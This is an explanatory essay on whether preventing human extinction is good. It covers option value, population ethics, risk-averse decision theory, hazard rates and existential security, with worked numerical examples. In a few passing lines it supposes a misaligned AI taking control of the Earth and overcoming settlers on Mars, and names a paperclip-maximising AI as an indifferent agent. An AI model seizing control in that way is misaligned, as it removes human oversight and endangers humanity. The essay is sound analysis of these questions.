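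Rozendal accepts that we are uncertain about the future and that extinction is mostly irreversible, though another intelligent species might evolve on Earth if humans died out. The argument is weakest where it requires successors who are both able and willing to change course.

### Who will be able to stop?

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) explains why such successors may be missing when we most need them. In the paper, "stopping" means deciding not to settle space, since futures with space settlement contain most of the beings who might ever live. To decide this for moral reasons, future people would have to understand what settlement would lead to and care enough to give up the economic gains. They would also have to prevent every group from settling space, because a single group could begin on its own.

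People who met all these conditions would probably be fairly humane if they did settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures in which indifferent or malicious agents hold power, and those agents would not stop.

They illustrate this with invented numbers for the value of settling space. We don't know whether careful reflection would lead us to conclude that preventing suffering matters most, or to hold a balanced view that also values creating happiness. We also don't know whether good or indifferent agents will be in control.

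| View we would reach on reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, settlement is worth −3.75 on average. Good agents who learned that preventing suffering matters most would stay at home, which would raise the value of their case from −10 to 0. Nobody would prevent settlement in the −100 case. The average would rise to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. If somebody could stop settlement in all three negative cases, the option would be worth 28.75.

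Rozendal reaches the same conclusion by asking which future societies would be both able and motivated to change course. Those societies would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, so their futures would probably be good already. A later post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, applies this to the worst "s-risks", which are risks of astronomical suffering. A society whose members could reflect carefully and agree to stop probably wouldn't have become a dystopia. The post quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who wrote that leaving the decision to later generations helps "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

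An average can hide this problem. Suppose the future is good (+100) with a probability of 70 per cent and bad (−100) with a probability of 30 per cent, while extinction is worth 0. Successors could stop in 90 per cent of good worlds but only 5 per cent of bad ones. If nobody ever stops, survival is worth 70 − 30 = 40. The average ability to stop is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5% = 64.5%.

It is tempting to apply this average to the bad worlds, which would make the option worth

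0.3 × 64.5% × 100 = 19.35.

But successors can stop only 5 per cent of the bad worlds, and stopping a good world gains nothing. The option is really worth

0.3 × 5% × 100 = 1.5.

Survival is therefore worth 41.5, not about 59. Almost all the worlds in which successors could stop are ones where stopping would be a mistake. Rozendal points out that a small group might end humanity even though humanity's future looked excellent. If successors who could stop a good world did so by mistake 2.4 per cent of the time, the loss would cancel the 1.5 gained from the ability to stop.

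Survival is worth securing in this example even without the option. But the argument was supposed to persuade pessimists, and for them it matters a great deal how many bad futures successors could stop. If successors could stop 64.5 per cent, survival would be better than extinction for anyone who gave a good future more than about a 26 per cent chance. If they could stop only 5 per cent, that threshold would rise to about 49 per cent, close to the 50 per cent required with no option at all.

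### Other reasons to prevent extinction

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated in a rough model that the option was worth 0.07 when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9. They still concluded, for four main reasons, that efforts to reduce extinction risk, at least from causes other than AI, are good in expectation on many moral views that judge acts by their consequences.

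Future agents may share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or they may care about things we are indifferent to. They are much less likely to want exactly what we would most deplore. An AI that wants only to make paperclips, for example, would not care whether people are happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future agents to put far more resources into deliberately creating happiness than into deliberately creating suffering. They accept that indifferent agents can still cause terrible harm as a side effect, as people do in factory farming.

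They also compare human successors with the other species, aliens or runaway AI that might settle space instead. Human successors would probably share more of our values than these would. Someone who expects human settlement to be bad should therefore expect the alternatives to be worse, and should be less inclined to think extinction would prevent harm.

Human successors might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally. In that case, they assume, altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing existing harm. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would share as on opposite goals, such as cruelty. As a share of the resources spent on either kind of goal, they would then relieve roughly

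0.2 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 5%

and create about 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Survival would reduce suffering overall, even for someone who saw no value in creating happiness.

Their last reason is that work to prevent extinction also helps prevent smaller catastrophes. A pandemic or nuclear war is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values or develop dangerous technology in an arms race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing these smaller catastrophes adds about half as much long-term benefit as preventing extinction itself. Rozendal also gives weight to this effect, but concludes that the overall value of the work depends on how likely such catastrophes are to end in extinction and how confident we are in moral views that prioritize suffering.

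Critics have challenged all four reasons. A good life may require many things at once, such as freedom, knowledge and company, but intense pain alone is enough to make a life bad. Indifferent agents might therefore create suffering by accident more easily than happiness. Critics also suspect that the civilisations that spread furthest will tend to value spreading, whether or not the lives they create are good.

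On the threat from other settlers, a pessimist needs more than the claim that they would be worse than humans. Let p be the chance that others settle our region if humans die out, and let x be how many times as bad their settlement would be. Human survival is then the lesser evil only if

p × x > 1.

If p is 75 per cent, as in the earlier calculation from MacAskill's figures, x must be more than about 1.33. Others might also arrive millions of years later and reach less of space, which would reduce the harm they could do.

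The estimate about relieving suffering depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. Some critics think we can justify at most 10 to 1. At that ratio, future agents would relieve 4.5 per cent and create 10 per cent, so survival would increase suffering. The amounts relieved and created are equal at 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a ratio of 21 to 1 from one of 40 to 1.

The side effects are the least speculative of the four reasons because they depend on what happens in the coming decades or centuries. Critics reply that people who want peace and coordination could promote them directly. This weakens the case for making extinction prevention the main goal, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction is harmful.

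### When extra lives don't count as a gain

The example gave the good future a value of +100. Whether that value is right depends partly on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) examines how the answer varies between theories.

Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's lifetime welfare, so every life worth living makes the world better. Critical-level utilitarianism first subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare:

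value = Σ (uᵢ − c).

Suppose a future contains ten billion people, each with a welfare of 5. Total utilitarianism gives it a value of 50 billion. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level c of 6 gives it a value of −10 billion, although everyone in it has a life worth living. Whether wise successors should stop this future would depend on which theory is applied.

Someone who is unsure between the two theories might average their verdicts. If they have confidence q in total utilitarianism, they will mostly act as if the critical level were (1 − q) × c. With q at 50 per cent, the level falls to 3 and the future is worth 20 billion. Mogensen observes that such averaging tends to make the future look worse. Plausible critical-level theories set the level at zero or above. Similarly, some theories treat inequality as bad and others as neutral, but no plausible one treats it as good.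 Average utilitarianism can sometimes make the future look better.

Effects on animals can also change the answer. People have reduced the populations of many wild species, which counts against human survival if those animals have lives worth living. But if the lives are only slightly good, they probably fall below the critical level. By that standard, the loss of wildlife would improve the world, a result Mogensen calls astonishing.

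The procreation asymmetry is a different view, on which adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life makes it neither better nor worse. Many philosophers have thought that it favours extinction. To see why, replace the good future's +100 with 0. With the 5 per cent chance of stopping a bad future, survival is worth

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 95% × (−100) = −28.5.

Mogensen argues that if adding a person is "neutral", this can't mean that the addition is worth exactly zero. Suppose Ann exists, and we could add Ben with a welfare of either 5 or 6. If both additions left the world exactly as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good. But the world where Ben has 6 is better, because he is better off there and Ann is no worse off. People who accept the asymmetry should instead say that the enlarged worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good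 as the world without Ben.

This kind of neutrality can absorb a loss. Compare three worlds:

- A: Ann has 5, and Ben doesn't exist.
- B: Ann has 5, and Ben has 1.
- C: Ann and Ben both have 4.

C is better than B because it has more total welfare, shared equally. B is not worse than A, because adding Ben's life is neutral. So C is not worse than A, even though Ann is worse off in C. Similarly, a future with some miserable lives and many happy ones need not be worse than extinction.

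But neutrality can also cancel out a gain. If Ann had 6 and Ben had 1, similar reasoning shows that this outcome would not be better than A, even though Ann is better off. The asymmetry therefore gives less support to extinction than many people thought, but it also makes it hard to show that survival is better. If a good future is neither better nor worse than extinction, no single number can represent what the option is worth.

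### Survival as a gamble

People who agree about the value of every outcome can still disagree about how much risk to accept. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative to expected value that lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. We start with the value of the worst outcome, then add the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this gives the ordinary expected value. For a cautious person, we can use r(p) = p².

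In the example with a 70 per cent chance of a good future, this gives

survival without stopping: −100 + 200 × 0.7² = −2

survival with stopping: −100 + 100 × 0.715² + 100 × 0.7² ≈ 0.1.

The cautious person prefers extinction in the first case but very slightly prefers survival in the second. The option is worth about 2.1 to them instead of 1.5. It changes the decision here only because the two choices were almost equal.

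The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used a model of this kind to argue that cautious altruists should prefer extinction. In the model, the future is most likely mediocre, with a one in 100,000 chance of being long and happy and a one in ten million chance of being equally long and miserable. Expected value favours survival, but a moderately cautious rule, with r(p) = p raised to any power above about 1.38, favours extinction.

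Mogensen replies that extinction is also a gamble, because a misaligned AI might take humanity's place. There may also be a great deal of happiness or misery elsewhere in the universe, and uncertainty about it can make a cautious person more willing to take risks. Suppose such a person can have 2 units of welfare for certain or an even chance of 1 or 4. With the risk function r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1.75, so they take the 2. If the result is added to an unknown background of 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, the certain gain scores 5.4 and the gamble 5.57, so they take the gamble.

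When Mogensen adds a large, uncertain background to Pettigrew's model, survival is better than extinction even with a power of 21. The background figures are deliberately crude, and nobody knows the true ones, but they show that caution doesn't automatically favour extinction. Buchak argues that people should be especially cautious when they decide for future generations. Mogensen rejects this, partly because it depends on our duties to individuals, which are separate from the question of which outcome is best.

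### Correction short of stopping

Defenders of the option value argument can reply that successors have other choices besides continuing and stopping. People living under a bad regime might be unable to end it but able to win some protection for its victims. If people in another 20 per cent of the bad worlds could halve the harm, this would add

0.3 × 20% × 50 = 3,

twice as much as the chance of stopping.

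Dividing futures into good and bad also leaves out societies of decent people who are making a terrible mistake. The rich, free society that treats conscious digital minds as property, from Forethought's work, might be one. Suppose a third of the bad worlds are like this, and that their people have a 50 per cent chance of noticing the mistake. They wouldn't need to end their civilisation. They could free the digital minds and turn a future worth −100 into one worth +100. With the other bad worlds unchanged, the option would be worth

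0.1 × 50% × 200 + 0.2 × 5% × 100 = 11.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often great harm comes from correctable mistakes rather than from rulers who don't care. An estimate could also count this benefit twice, though. Brauner and Grosse-Holz measure only the option of staying out of space, because their estimate of the future's value already allows for people learning and changing course in other ways.

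Defenders can also appeal to moral learning. Mogensen notes that someone who is unsure which moral theory is true may find it worth making sacrifices to get evidence, and extinction would end humanity's search for it. Gloor, though critical of the simple argument, accepts that our descendants may discover considerations that change which risks of suffering seem most serious. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that the option is worth more when our doubts are mainly about ethics and we trust our successors. But in their example, if good agents were certain to be in control, the option would raise the average only from 45 to 50, because good agents do little harm even when mistaken and so have little to correct.

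Learning also helps only if later generations care about the right question. A reader of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* commented that the argument works best when you are keeping your own options open, because humanity as a whole may choose differently from you. A civilisation might reflect for a long time and still accept enormous suffering for other goals. The reader compared this to paperclip-making machines that pause to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

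For this reason, it matters who will hold the option. In the original example, raising the chance of stopping a bad future from 5 to 25 per cent would increase the option's value from 1.5 to 7.5. Making bad rulers less likely to gain power would do more. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, one extra percentage point of survival is worth 0.415. Moving one percentage point of probability from bad to good futures, given survival, is worth

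0.8 × (1.00 + 0.95) = 1.56.

These figures don't measure how difficult either change would be, but they show why doubts about successors are a reason to improve the futures in which humanity survives. The critics draw this conclusion too. The post rejects increasing extinction risk and recommends putting some effort into improving the quality of the future. Other critics add that trying to cause extinction would be uncooperative toward people with different values, and could instead cause a terrible catastrophe that humanity survives.

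Some of this work may have a deadline. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a guide to reducing s-risks, warns that if people settle distant star systems before reflecting together, the distances could make it much harder for them to coordinate on any moral priority. People could then be wiser than they are today and still be unable to act on what they had learned.

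## What is existential security, and what depends on reaching it?

Option value depends on how long humanity can expect to last, because later generations can correct our mistakes only if they exist. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity's first aim should be existential security, which he defined as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Humanity would then undertake the long reflection, a safe period for working out what to do with the future, before achieving its potential.

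Ord divides reaching existential security into two tasks. The first is to preserve humanity's potential by getting through the dangers of the next few decades. The second is to protect that potential with lasting safeguards, so that failure becomes almost impossible. He compares the first task to fighting the latest fire and the second to making changes so that fire is never again a serious threat. People can work on both at once.

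The EA Forum's *Existential security* describes the goal as a stable state of "negligible" risk, but a risk that looks negligible in one century can make disaster almost certain over many. Ord doesn't ask for zero risk, because he thinks that target is impossible and might backfire.

### How low is low enough?

The hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe in a given period, if none has happened before. If the hazards in successive centuries are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is

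(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

If the hazard is 0.1 per cent in every century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and it tends to zero as the number of centuries grows. A much lower hazard only delays the decline. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a one in 100,000 chance of extinction every thousand years, which leaves less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving for a billion years.

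Now suppose the hazard starts at 10 per cent but halves each century. The first century is a hundred times as dangerous as in the previous case, yet the chance of surviving for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%.

The two cases differ because the halving hazards never add up to more than 20 per cent, while a constant hazard adds up without limit. As long as no single hazard is 100 per cent, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever if the sum of the hazards is finite, and no chance if it is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same condition for a hazard that varies continuously. The chance of survival is then e⁻ˣ, where X is the total area under the hazard curve.

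The chance of survival is at least 1 minus the sum of the hazards, so we can treat that sum as a budget. Ord uses this image and warns that humanity can't renew the budget once it is spent. In his example, the hazard starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century, so the hazards add up to 10 per cent and humanity has a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

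The hazard can tend to zero but fall too slowly to make long-run survival likely. If it is 1/10 in the first century, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is 9/(n + 9), which is under 1 per cent after 1,000 centuries.

If the future has a definite end, a constant hazard can be low enough for existential security. A hazard of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to 1 per cent over a trillion years. Natural hazards alone may exceed that rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that they have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. At that upper limit, humanity's chance of lasting a million years would be about 32 per cent, even if people removed every human-made danger.

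### What one safe century is worth

The later hazards also determine how much good we do by reducing risk today. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, demonstrated this with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life is worth v and carries the same hazard r, and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. Let F be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. If humanity survives the century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, so

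F = (1 − r) × (v + F), which gives v + F = v ÷ r.

Surviving this century is therefore worth v ÷ r. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, so the gain is

r × (v ÷ r) = v.

Eliminating this century's risk gains one century's worth of value, however high the hazard, because a higher hazard means more risk to remove but proportionally less value to expect from surviving. At a hazard of 20 per cent per century, those who survive this century can expect five centuries' worth of value, including the present one. At 0.1 per cent, they can expect a thousand centuries' worth. In both cases, multiplying the risk by the expected value gives one century's worth.

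If an act removes only a fraction f of this century's risk, it gains f × v. If it instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it gains less when the hazard is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5v if the hazard is 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005v if it is 20 per cent. Thorstad concludes that, unless they add something to the model, people who think existential risk is very high should value reducing it less than optimists do.

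A century of human life is still worth a great deal. If v is ten billion lives, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a billion lives. Thorstad accepts that some work to reduce risk may be worthwhile for its benefits to people alive today, but he disputes the further claim that it has astronomical value, which Bostrom's calculation of 10¹⁶ future lives seemed to support.

Making later centuries more valuable changes the result, but mostly for optimists. Thorstad considers a future in which value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, its square or its cube. He mentions the cube because a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed in all directions would fill a volume that grows in this way. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth:

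| How the value of a century grows | If the hazard is 20% | If the hazard is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | about 75,000,000v |

If a pessimist is right that the hazard is high, reducing it in every future century doesn't add much value either. With a hazard of 20 per cent per century and no growth, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.56v. Even permanently cutting it by nine tenths, which no known policy could achieve, is worth only 45v.

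### The time of perils

To combine a high risk today with an astronomical value for reducing it, we need the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how to prevent this. Suppose the hazard is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level s. Surviving into the safe period is worth v(1 − s) ÷ s, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

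f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s) ÷ s.

The first part is the benefit during the perilous centuries, and is always less than v. The second part comes from the safe centuries afterwards. It can be enormous, but only if the perils are short and the later hazard is very low. With r at 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth:

| Later hazard per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
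|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only a weekend and a long life may follow, the person should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If it will last a year, they are almost certain to die anyway and might do better to enjoy the days they have.

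People don't have to be confident that the danger will pass, though. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the perils will last two centuries and give way to a hazard of 0.01 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that the hazard will stay at 20 per cent for ever. The same 10 per cent cut is then worth

0.1 × 160v + 0.9 × 0.1v ≈ 16v,

and over 99 per cent of this comes from the less likely possibility. Thorstad's models therefore weaken the case for an astronomical value only to the extent that we find a short time of perils very improbable.

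We can't tell from published estimates of risk how probable existential security is. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament in which two groups put total extinction risk by 2100 at 1 and 6 per cent. These figures are totals up to a date, and the same total can come from different patterns of risk over time. A 20 per cent risk over a century could come from a hazard of about 0.22 per cent a year that never falls, or from ten very dangerous years followed by almost complete safety. In the second case, there is no reason to expect another 20 per cent risk in the century after.

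### Cumulative risk, background risk and population

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to published estimates, starting with Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one part in 10⁸ would be worth a hundred million lives. This is true only if the cut applies to cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 10⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries, a constant hazard would have to be below about two in a million per century. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many writers estimate for this century.

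Reducing cumulative risk doesn't always require action in every century. If we cut this century's risk by d, and Q is the chance of surviving all the later centuries, the chance of surviving throughout rises by d × Q. If Q is a half, a cut of two parts in 10⁸ this century raises that chance by one part in 10⁸. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, Q is practically zero and no cut this century could achieve the same gain. Thorstad's criticism is therefore strong against people who ignore Q, but those who expect the period of high risk to end can answer it.

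Thorstad also found that estimates for one danger often ignore all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had assessed a hypothetical $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, so a catastrophe would destroy 10¹⁶ years of life. If the biological risk is 2 per cent per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents for each year of life saved. When Thorstad included a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes, the cost rose to $50. When he also assumed that the programme affects only this century's risk, it rose to $250. His benchmark for the best work in global health is about $100 for each year of life saved.

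The same programme would be more cost-effective in a safer world. If the biological risk were 0.5 per cent and the total hazard 1 per cent, the last version of the calculation would give a cost of $50 per year of life. The programme would prevent only a quarter as many biological catastrophes this century, but the people it saved would have a much longer future ahead of them.

Thorstad's third criticism is about population. Bostrom and others estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers try to predict how many there will be. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion this century and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected what would happen if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman. Each generation would be about a sixth smaller than the last, so the total number of future births would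 be around 20 to 30 billion, even with no extinction risk.

That total depends on a fertility rate holding for many centuries, a bold extrapolation from a few decades of data. Groups that have more children might become most of the population, though Thorstad notes that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too. Digital minds might reproduce by copying, and their population growth might follow quite different rules.

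Thorstad shows that population growth matters even in a model that assumes rapid settlement of space. In Christian Tarsney's version, humanity starts to expand at a tenth of the speed of light in a thousand years. A particular project to reduce extinction risk then does more good than spending the same money on global health if the annual extinction risk is below 0.0135 per cent. If each settlement instead takes a thousand years to fill up before its people have a reason to move on, as Thorstad supposed, the annual risk must be below 0.00145 per cent.

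### Would humanity be safer on many planets?

Anyone who expects a safer future has to explain why the hazard would fall from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent, a 2,000-fold drop, within a few centuries.

If disasters on different planets were independent, settling more planets could make the hazard per century fall quickly enough for its sum over time to stay finite. For example, if each planet had a 10 per cent chance of disaster in a century, the chance of six planets all failing in that century would be one in a million. But if there were also a 1 per cent chance per century of a disaster that could reach every planet, the total hazard per century would never fall below 1 per cent, however many planets people settled.

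Most existential risk appears to come from human activity. Ord estimates natural risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, so removing all of it would barely change his total of one in six. He expects most of the danger to come from engineered pathogens and misaligned AI. Thorstad doubts that settling Mars would protect against either, since an AI able to take control of the Earth could probably also overcome a few settlers on Mars, and people able to create a lethal pathogen could probably send it there. Settlements light-years apart would be better protected, but people will not settle many star systems for thousands of years. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving even ten centuries. Some writers also argue that space settlement would increase the risk of war.

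### Could wiser institutions keep the risk low?

Ord thinks of humanity as an adolescent that could grow in prudence, patience and unity, and so learn to handle its power. Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why humanity should mature soon or how doing so would reduce risk so much. For example, India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would care about less than seven times as many people as either of their governments does now. Even compared with the government of a country with 5 per cent, it would care about only twenty times as many, far short of the increase in safety required.

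That comparison is not quite fair, because a twentyfold increase in concern need not produce a twentyfold fall in risk. If two rival states are racing to build a dangerous weapon, uniting them might end the race. But the example shows that the argument leaves a lot unsettled.

Keeping the hazard low is another problem, because each generation pays for its own safety measures while most of the benefit goes to people not yet born, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless. If the target is a hazard of one in a million per century, a generation that runs a risk of one in ten uses up the allowance of 100,000 centuries. Ord answers that some efforts reduce risk in many centuries at once. For example, a good institution or a way to defend against a kind of weapon doesn't have to be created again every century. The hazard could therefore fall even if each generation made the same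 effort, provided that later generations maintained what they inherited.

### Could we run out of dangerous inventions?

Bostrom expects fewer dangerous technologies to remain undiscovered once civilisation reaches technological maturity, because people will have drawn nearly all the balls from his urn of possible inventions. Suppose 100 dangerous inventions lie ahead, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying civilisation when people first develop it. The chance of surviving them all is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, and no such danger remains afterwards.

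The inventions would remain, however. Nuclear weapons were still dangerous after people had survived the first tests. Economists distinguish transition risk, which comes from moving to a new technology, from state risk, which continues for as long as the technology exists. If each of the 100 inventions kept a hazard of only 0.001 per cent per century, together they would produce a constant hazard of about 0.1 per cent per century, which gives the same 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 centuries that we began with. A limited stock of inventions brings security only if people also keep improving their defences or eliminate the inventions they can't defend against.

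This distinction also affects the case for stopping technological progress, which would nearly eliminate transition risk but leave people facing the state risk from existing technologies. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* overlooked that state risk when they expected the hazard to fall almost to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous.

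### Can growth pay for safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth could make humanity safer. In their first model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity takes 100 years to pass through levels with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, so the chance of getting through is e⁻⁰·², or 82 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, humanity spends only 50 years at those levels and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Faster progress raises the hazard sooner but also ends it sooner. If no later level is safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

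This doesn't explain why later technology should be safe. Their second model gives an economic reason. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard is

constant × Aᵃ × xᵇ,

where b is greater than both a and 1. Technology raises the hazard, and restraint lowers it. Actual consumption, C, is A × x, so we can write the hazard as

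constant × Cᵇ ÷ Aᵇ⁻ᵃ.

If people kept their consumption fixed while technology advanced, the hazard would fall. With a = 1 and b = 2, for example, it would halve every time technology doubled. People will want some of the extra consumption, but the richer they are, the less another unit adds to their welfare and the more they have to lose by dying. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, then under the best policy, safety spending is high enough that the cumulative risk is finite. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

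Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model in which consumption, rather than technology, caused the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new model, where technology raises the hazard directly, is robust to his criticism. The new model still assumes that restraint is powerful enough, since b has to be greater than a. Safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, Ord opposes developing asteroid-deflection technology because people could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

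Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a planner who chooses the best policy. Real governments would each suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so each has a reason to leave safety to the others. Bostrom adds that even a world government would receive only a small share of the benefit of safety, because most of it goes to people who don't yet exist. The planner in the model doesn't need to care much about the distant future, but must act for everyone now alive.

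Faster growth can make long-run survival impossible if safety doesn't keep up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace and the hazard at time t is (1 + t)ᵏ⁻², where k is higher if technology grows faster. The cumulative risk is finite if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models advanced AI that speeds up growth without reducing existential risk. In one version the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, and in another it rises towards a fixed limit. The cumulative risk is infinite in both versions, so extinction is eventually certain.

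In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a reason to doubt that stagnation is safe, because some dangerous technologies already exist. It doesn't mean that speeding up every technology is safe, and they accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

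### Would aligned AI end the danger?

Thorstad set aside one reason to expect risk to fall because it raised too many separate questions. An AI system that shared human goals and was much more capable than people might prevent the misuse of other technologies and help humanity settle space. It might therefore cause the very large and rapid drop in risk that other explanations don't account for. Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (2023) divides this argument into 18 premises, including that people will solve the problem of building such a system before something else destroys them, that the system will be able to deal with every other existential risk, and that it will keep doing so indefinitely.

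Bernard also describes ways the argument could fail even if people build AI with the right goals. The AI might advance biological weapons faster than it improves defences. Political disagreement might prevent people from using it to reduce risk. Humanity might also get through this time of perils and then enter another.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each were 90 per cent likely, the argument would have a 15 per cent chance of being right. At 80 per cent each, the chance would be under 2 per cent. But the premises are probably not independent, since a world in which AI can solve one existential risk is probably a world in which it can solve others, and Bernard accepts that some of them may be unnecessary. He recommends a low credence in this version of the time of perils without defending a particular figure. One of the researchers he quotes thinks humanity is more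 than 50 per cent likely to reach a robustly safe state within a few centuries. At that credence, surviving until then would have at least half the value it would have if safety were certain to follow.

### When risk and value both change

Real histories would not have one hazard for N centuries and another for ever after. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, allows both risk and value to change every year. If rₜ is the hazard in year t and vₜ is the value of that year, the expected value of the future is

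(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

An act changes some of the hazards, and its value is the difference between the new total and the old one. Muñoz Morán also considers how long the act's effect lasts. A law on computing power might last until the next election, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, every year is worth the same, and the hazard is about 0.22 per cent a year for a century and 0.01 per cent a year after that. Halving the hazard for the first five years is worth about 29 years of life at today's value. If the hazard never fell, this would be worth only about 2.5 years. If the hazard does fall after a century, halving it for the first 50 years would be worth about 290 years. How long a measure lasts can therefore matter as much as whether the hazard will fall, although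 the earlier calculations assumed that measures last either one century or for ever.

The 10,000-year limit also matters. If humanity reached existential security and time had no end, each later century would have at least some fixed chance of containing people. Adding up the same value for every century would give an infinite total, so the formula could not rank two policies that both led to security. Muñoz Morán therefore allows the universe to end at a chosen date. We could instead compare policies by their chance of reaching security, which is close to what maxipok recommends.

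### A safe trajectory

Security depends on the sum of all future hazards, so the safest choice for this century may not be the safest overall. This is why, in Bostrom's analogy, a rocket shouldn't hover to save fuel. For the same reason, he recommends a sustainable trajectory rather than a state that people could stay in for some time.

Suppose humanity can either hover, facing a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe every century for ever, or climb, accepting a 15 per cent risk in one century to reach a position where the total risk from then on is only 5 per cent. After one century, hovering looks far better, with a 99.5 per cent chance of survival against 85 per cent. But climbing gives an 81 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.95) of surviving for ever. The chance of surviving by hovering falls below that after 43 centuries, and below 1 per cent after about 920.

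The calculation reverses if the safe position doesn't exist, because humanity would take a 15 per cent risk and still face a hazard of 0.5 per cent after the climb. It also matters whether people have to climb now. If they could use another century of hovering to learn how to cut the risk of the climb from 15 to 10 per cent, waiting would add a 0.5 per cent risk but still raise the chance of lasting survival from 81 to 85 per cent.

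### How would anyone know?

A long period without catastrophe would be weak evidence of security. Suppose people think the hazard is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million per century. Ten quiet centuries would hardly change their view, because both hazards make ten quiet centuries very likely. After 1,000 quiet centuries, they could be only 73 per cent confident in the lower figure. To rule out a hazard above one in a million at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, they would need about three million quiet centuries.

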